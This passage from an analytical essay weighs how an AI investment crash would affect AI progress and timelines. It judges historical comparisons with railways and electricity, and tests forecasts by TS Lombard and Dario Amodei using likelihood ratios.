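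The estimate depends mainly on what limits AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume the limit is compute. When they add human researchers to their model, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by 45%. But the model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on the same chips. In a 2025 paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. If most of the recent acceleration came from AI doing research, as METR believes happened at Anthropic, a model without AI researchers probably overstates how much a crash would slow AI progress.

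A crash in America might also slow AI less in other countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term.

#### What a crash would tell us

A crash could be a reason to revise AI timelines even if it didn't slow progress, because it could reveal that investors had seen signs of trouble in the technology. A contributor to the online discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped* pointed out that huge investments by at least five competing companies are evidence that the research looks promising to several independent buyers. A reader who shortened their timelines because of the boom should therefore lengthen them after a bust.

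The argument is consistent, but the companies' spending is weak evidence that AI progress will continue, and a crash would be weak evidence that it is about to stall. The Bank for International Settlements suggested that the companies may be spending because their rivals are, which would make their decisions less independent than they look. Crashes follow about half of such booms, whatever the technology does next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader sees a 30% chance that AI progress is about to stall. If a crash happens 70% of the time when progress stalls and 50% of the time when it doesn't, a crash raises that chance only to 37.5%.

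These estimates support moving timelines back by several months to about a year after a severe crash, and by more if compute turns out to be the only thing that matters. A fall in share prices alone, like the one since June, supports a much smaller change while the biggest buyers are still increasing their spending.

### Are past technologies a fair comparison?

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks people turn to history because it is comforting. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) lists popular comparisons, such as the rise of fascism and the nuclear arms race, and points out that people know the world survived them. Fascism was defeated, and the superpowers managed the arms race. People who use these comparisons may therefore underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

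He argues in particular against comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. He stresses that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" pay for AI. A colleague he cites adds that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

Tooze's argument is a good reason to distrust political comparisons, but it supports the financial comparison. AI shares speculators, risky debt and complicated financing with railways and American power companies. His warning about comfort still applies to a popular version of investment history, in which the shareholders lose their money and everyone else keeps the railway. That is roughly what happened in the 1840s, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will be safe or that its benefits will arrive on their own.

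The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for using the past to forecast AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but remained tools that people controlled. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because there are separate limits on how fast new methods can be invented, products can be developed, and people will adopt them.

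The slow spread of electric motors through American factories fits this account well. An article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025) likewise suggests that AI may rival steam and electricity but that its full economic effect will take time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as evidence that technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects, because he predicted the technology much more accurately.

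Their thesis is hard to test, however. In the guide, they describe its core as a very weak claim about how technology affects society, one that many readers find almost tautological. The original essay gave no probabilities. Its claim covers decades, so it can be checked only slowly, although fast and widespread automation of office work would be strong evidence against it.

AI may differ from earlier technologies because ordinary people could use it almost immediately. They already had phones and internet connections, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring first. Sharma makes this point too, though he still expects productivity gains to take decades. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel looked at how people use the tools and found their use so normal as to be boring. Quick access therefore doesn't prove that AI will quickly change how people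 work.

The more serious difference is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can help design its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has handed a growing share of its development work to AI and that this has sped up the work. It also says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable". Amodei has pointed out that self-improvement is a matter of degree, since companies have used AI for years for small jobs such as filtering data.

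Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect AI to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously. They still think that people and organisations will limit its effects. They see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work such as research.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, bases its case on two case studies. R&D World reports that each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models, web access and its own computer. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence against full automation in 2026, but it comes from only two cases, and the makers of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, have since replaced them. Reviewers also reject many papers by humans. The researchers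 plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is the right way to settle the matter.

Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, calls AI unprecedented but still looks to history for lessons. He says he has no special insight into what AI will do, a more cautious position than his 1998 forecast about the internet.

Past booms are most useful for judging claims about financing, because a company that cannot pay its lenders fails no matter what it sells. They are a reasonable guide to how quickly organisations change, but a poor guide to AI capability. Measured trends such as METR's are more useful for judging capability, even though forecasters have often misread them.

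### A sceptical forecast and an enthusiastic one

TS Lombard's October 2026 forecast is an unusually good one to test because it makes a claim about financing with a date and a size. Dario Perkins, the firm's chief strategist, thinks the AI investment boom will most likely end in early 2028, as 董 reports in *AI崩盘终极推演*. He expects the S&P 500 to fall by 30% and technology shares by 40%, wiping out about $20 trillion. A 40% fall is too small to meet the bust test, but we can still check the forecast against its own date and figures.

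Perkins also offers arguments that a reader can check. To justify current spending, the industry would need yearly revenue of $2.5–3 trillion by 2030, about fourteen times the present level, which means growing about 93% a year for four years. OpenAI was growing faster than that in the third quarter of 2026 but then stopped growing for two months, so the target is possible but demanding. Perkins adds that 1% of customers provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those customers are unprofitable start-ups that depend on investors' money. If he is right, a fall in investment would quickly reduce revenue. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, which should help outsiders check his claims.

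TS Lombard sells research to investors, and a dramatic forecast attracts attention. Calculations like this have also become common, and David Cahn published a similar one in 2023. So a likelihood ratio of 2 seems more reasonable than 4, and it would move a reader from a 50% chance of a bust to 67%. Someone who had already taken Cahn's calculation into account should move less. The date may be the weakest part of the forecast, because chip shares peaked four months before Perkins wrote. If the present fall is the bust, his date will have been more than a year too late, which is rare among bears.

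In September 2026, the head of Anthropic made a much more hopeful claim, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", meaning between 2031 and 2036 (Amodei, 2026). Because he wrote "could", no outcome would prove him wrong. A testable version would be that, by September 2036, approved cures will exist for more than half of the ten diseases that kill the most people today.

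That version depends heavily on clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. If trials and approval take seven years, a cure has to enter trials by 2029 to arrive by 2036. To arrive by 2031, it would have had to enter them by 2024. Confirming that a cancer has gone for good takes much longer than checking a mathematical proof, which a computer can do within hours. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the useful question is how to make drug testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. The claim is much more plausible if regulators agree to such changes.

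Most heads of AI companies would make a hopeful claim about medicine whether or not it came true, so Amodei's claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like a permanent bear's warning. This is so even though he may well be sincere, and his essay called for slower AI development, which is not an obvious way to sell AI. Several AI-designed drugs succeeding in late-stage trials before 2030 would be much stronger evidence.
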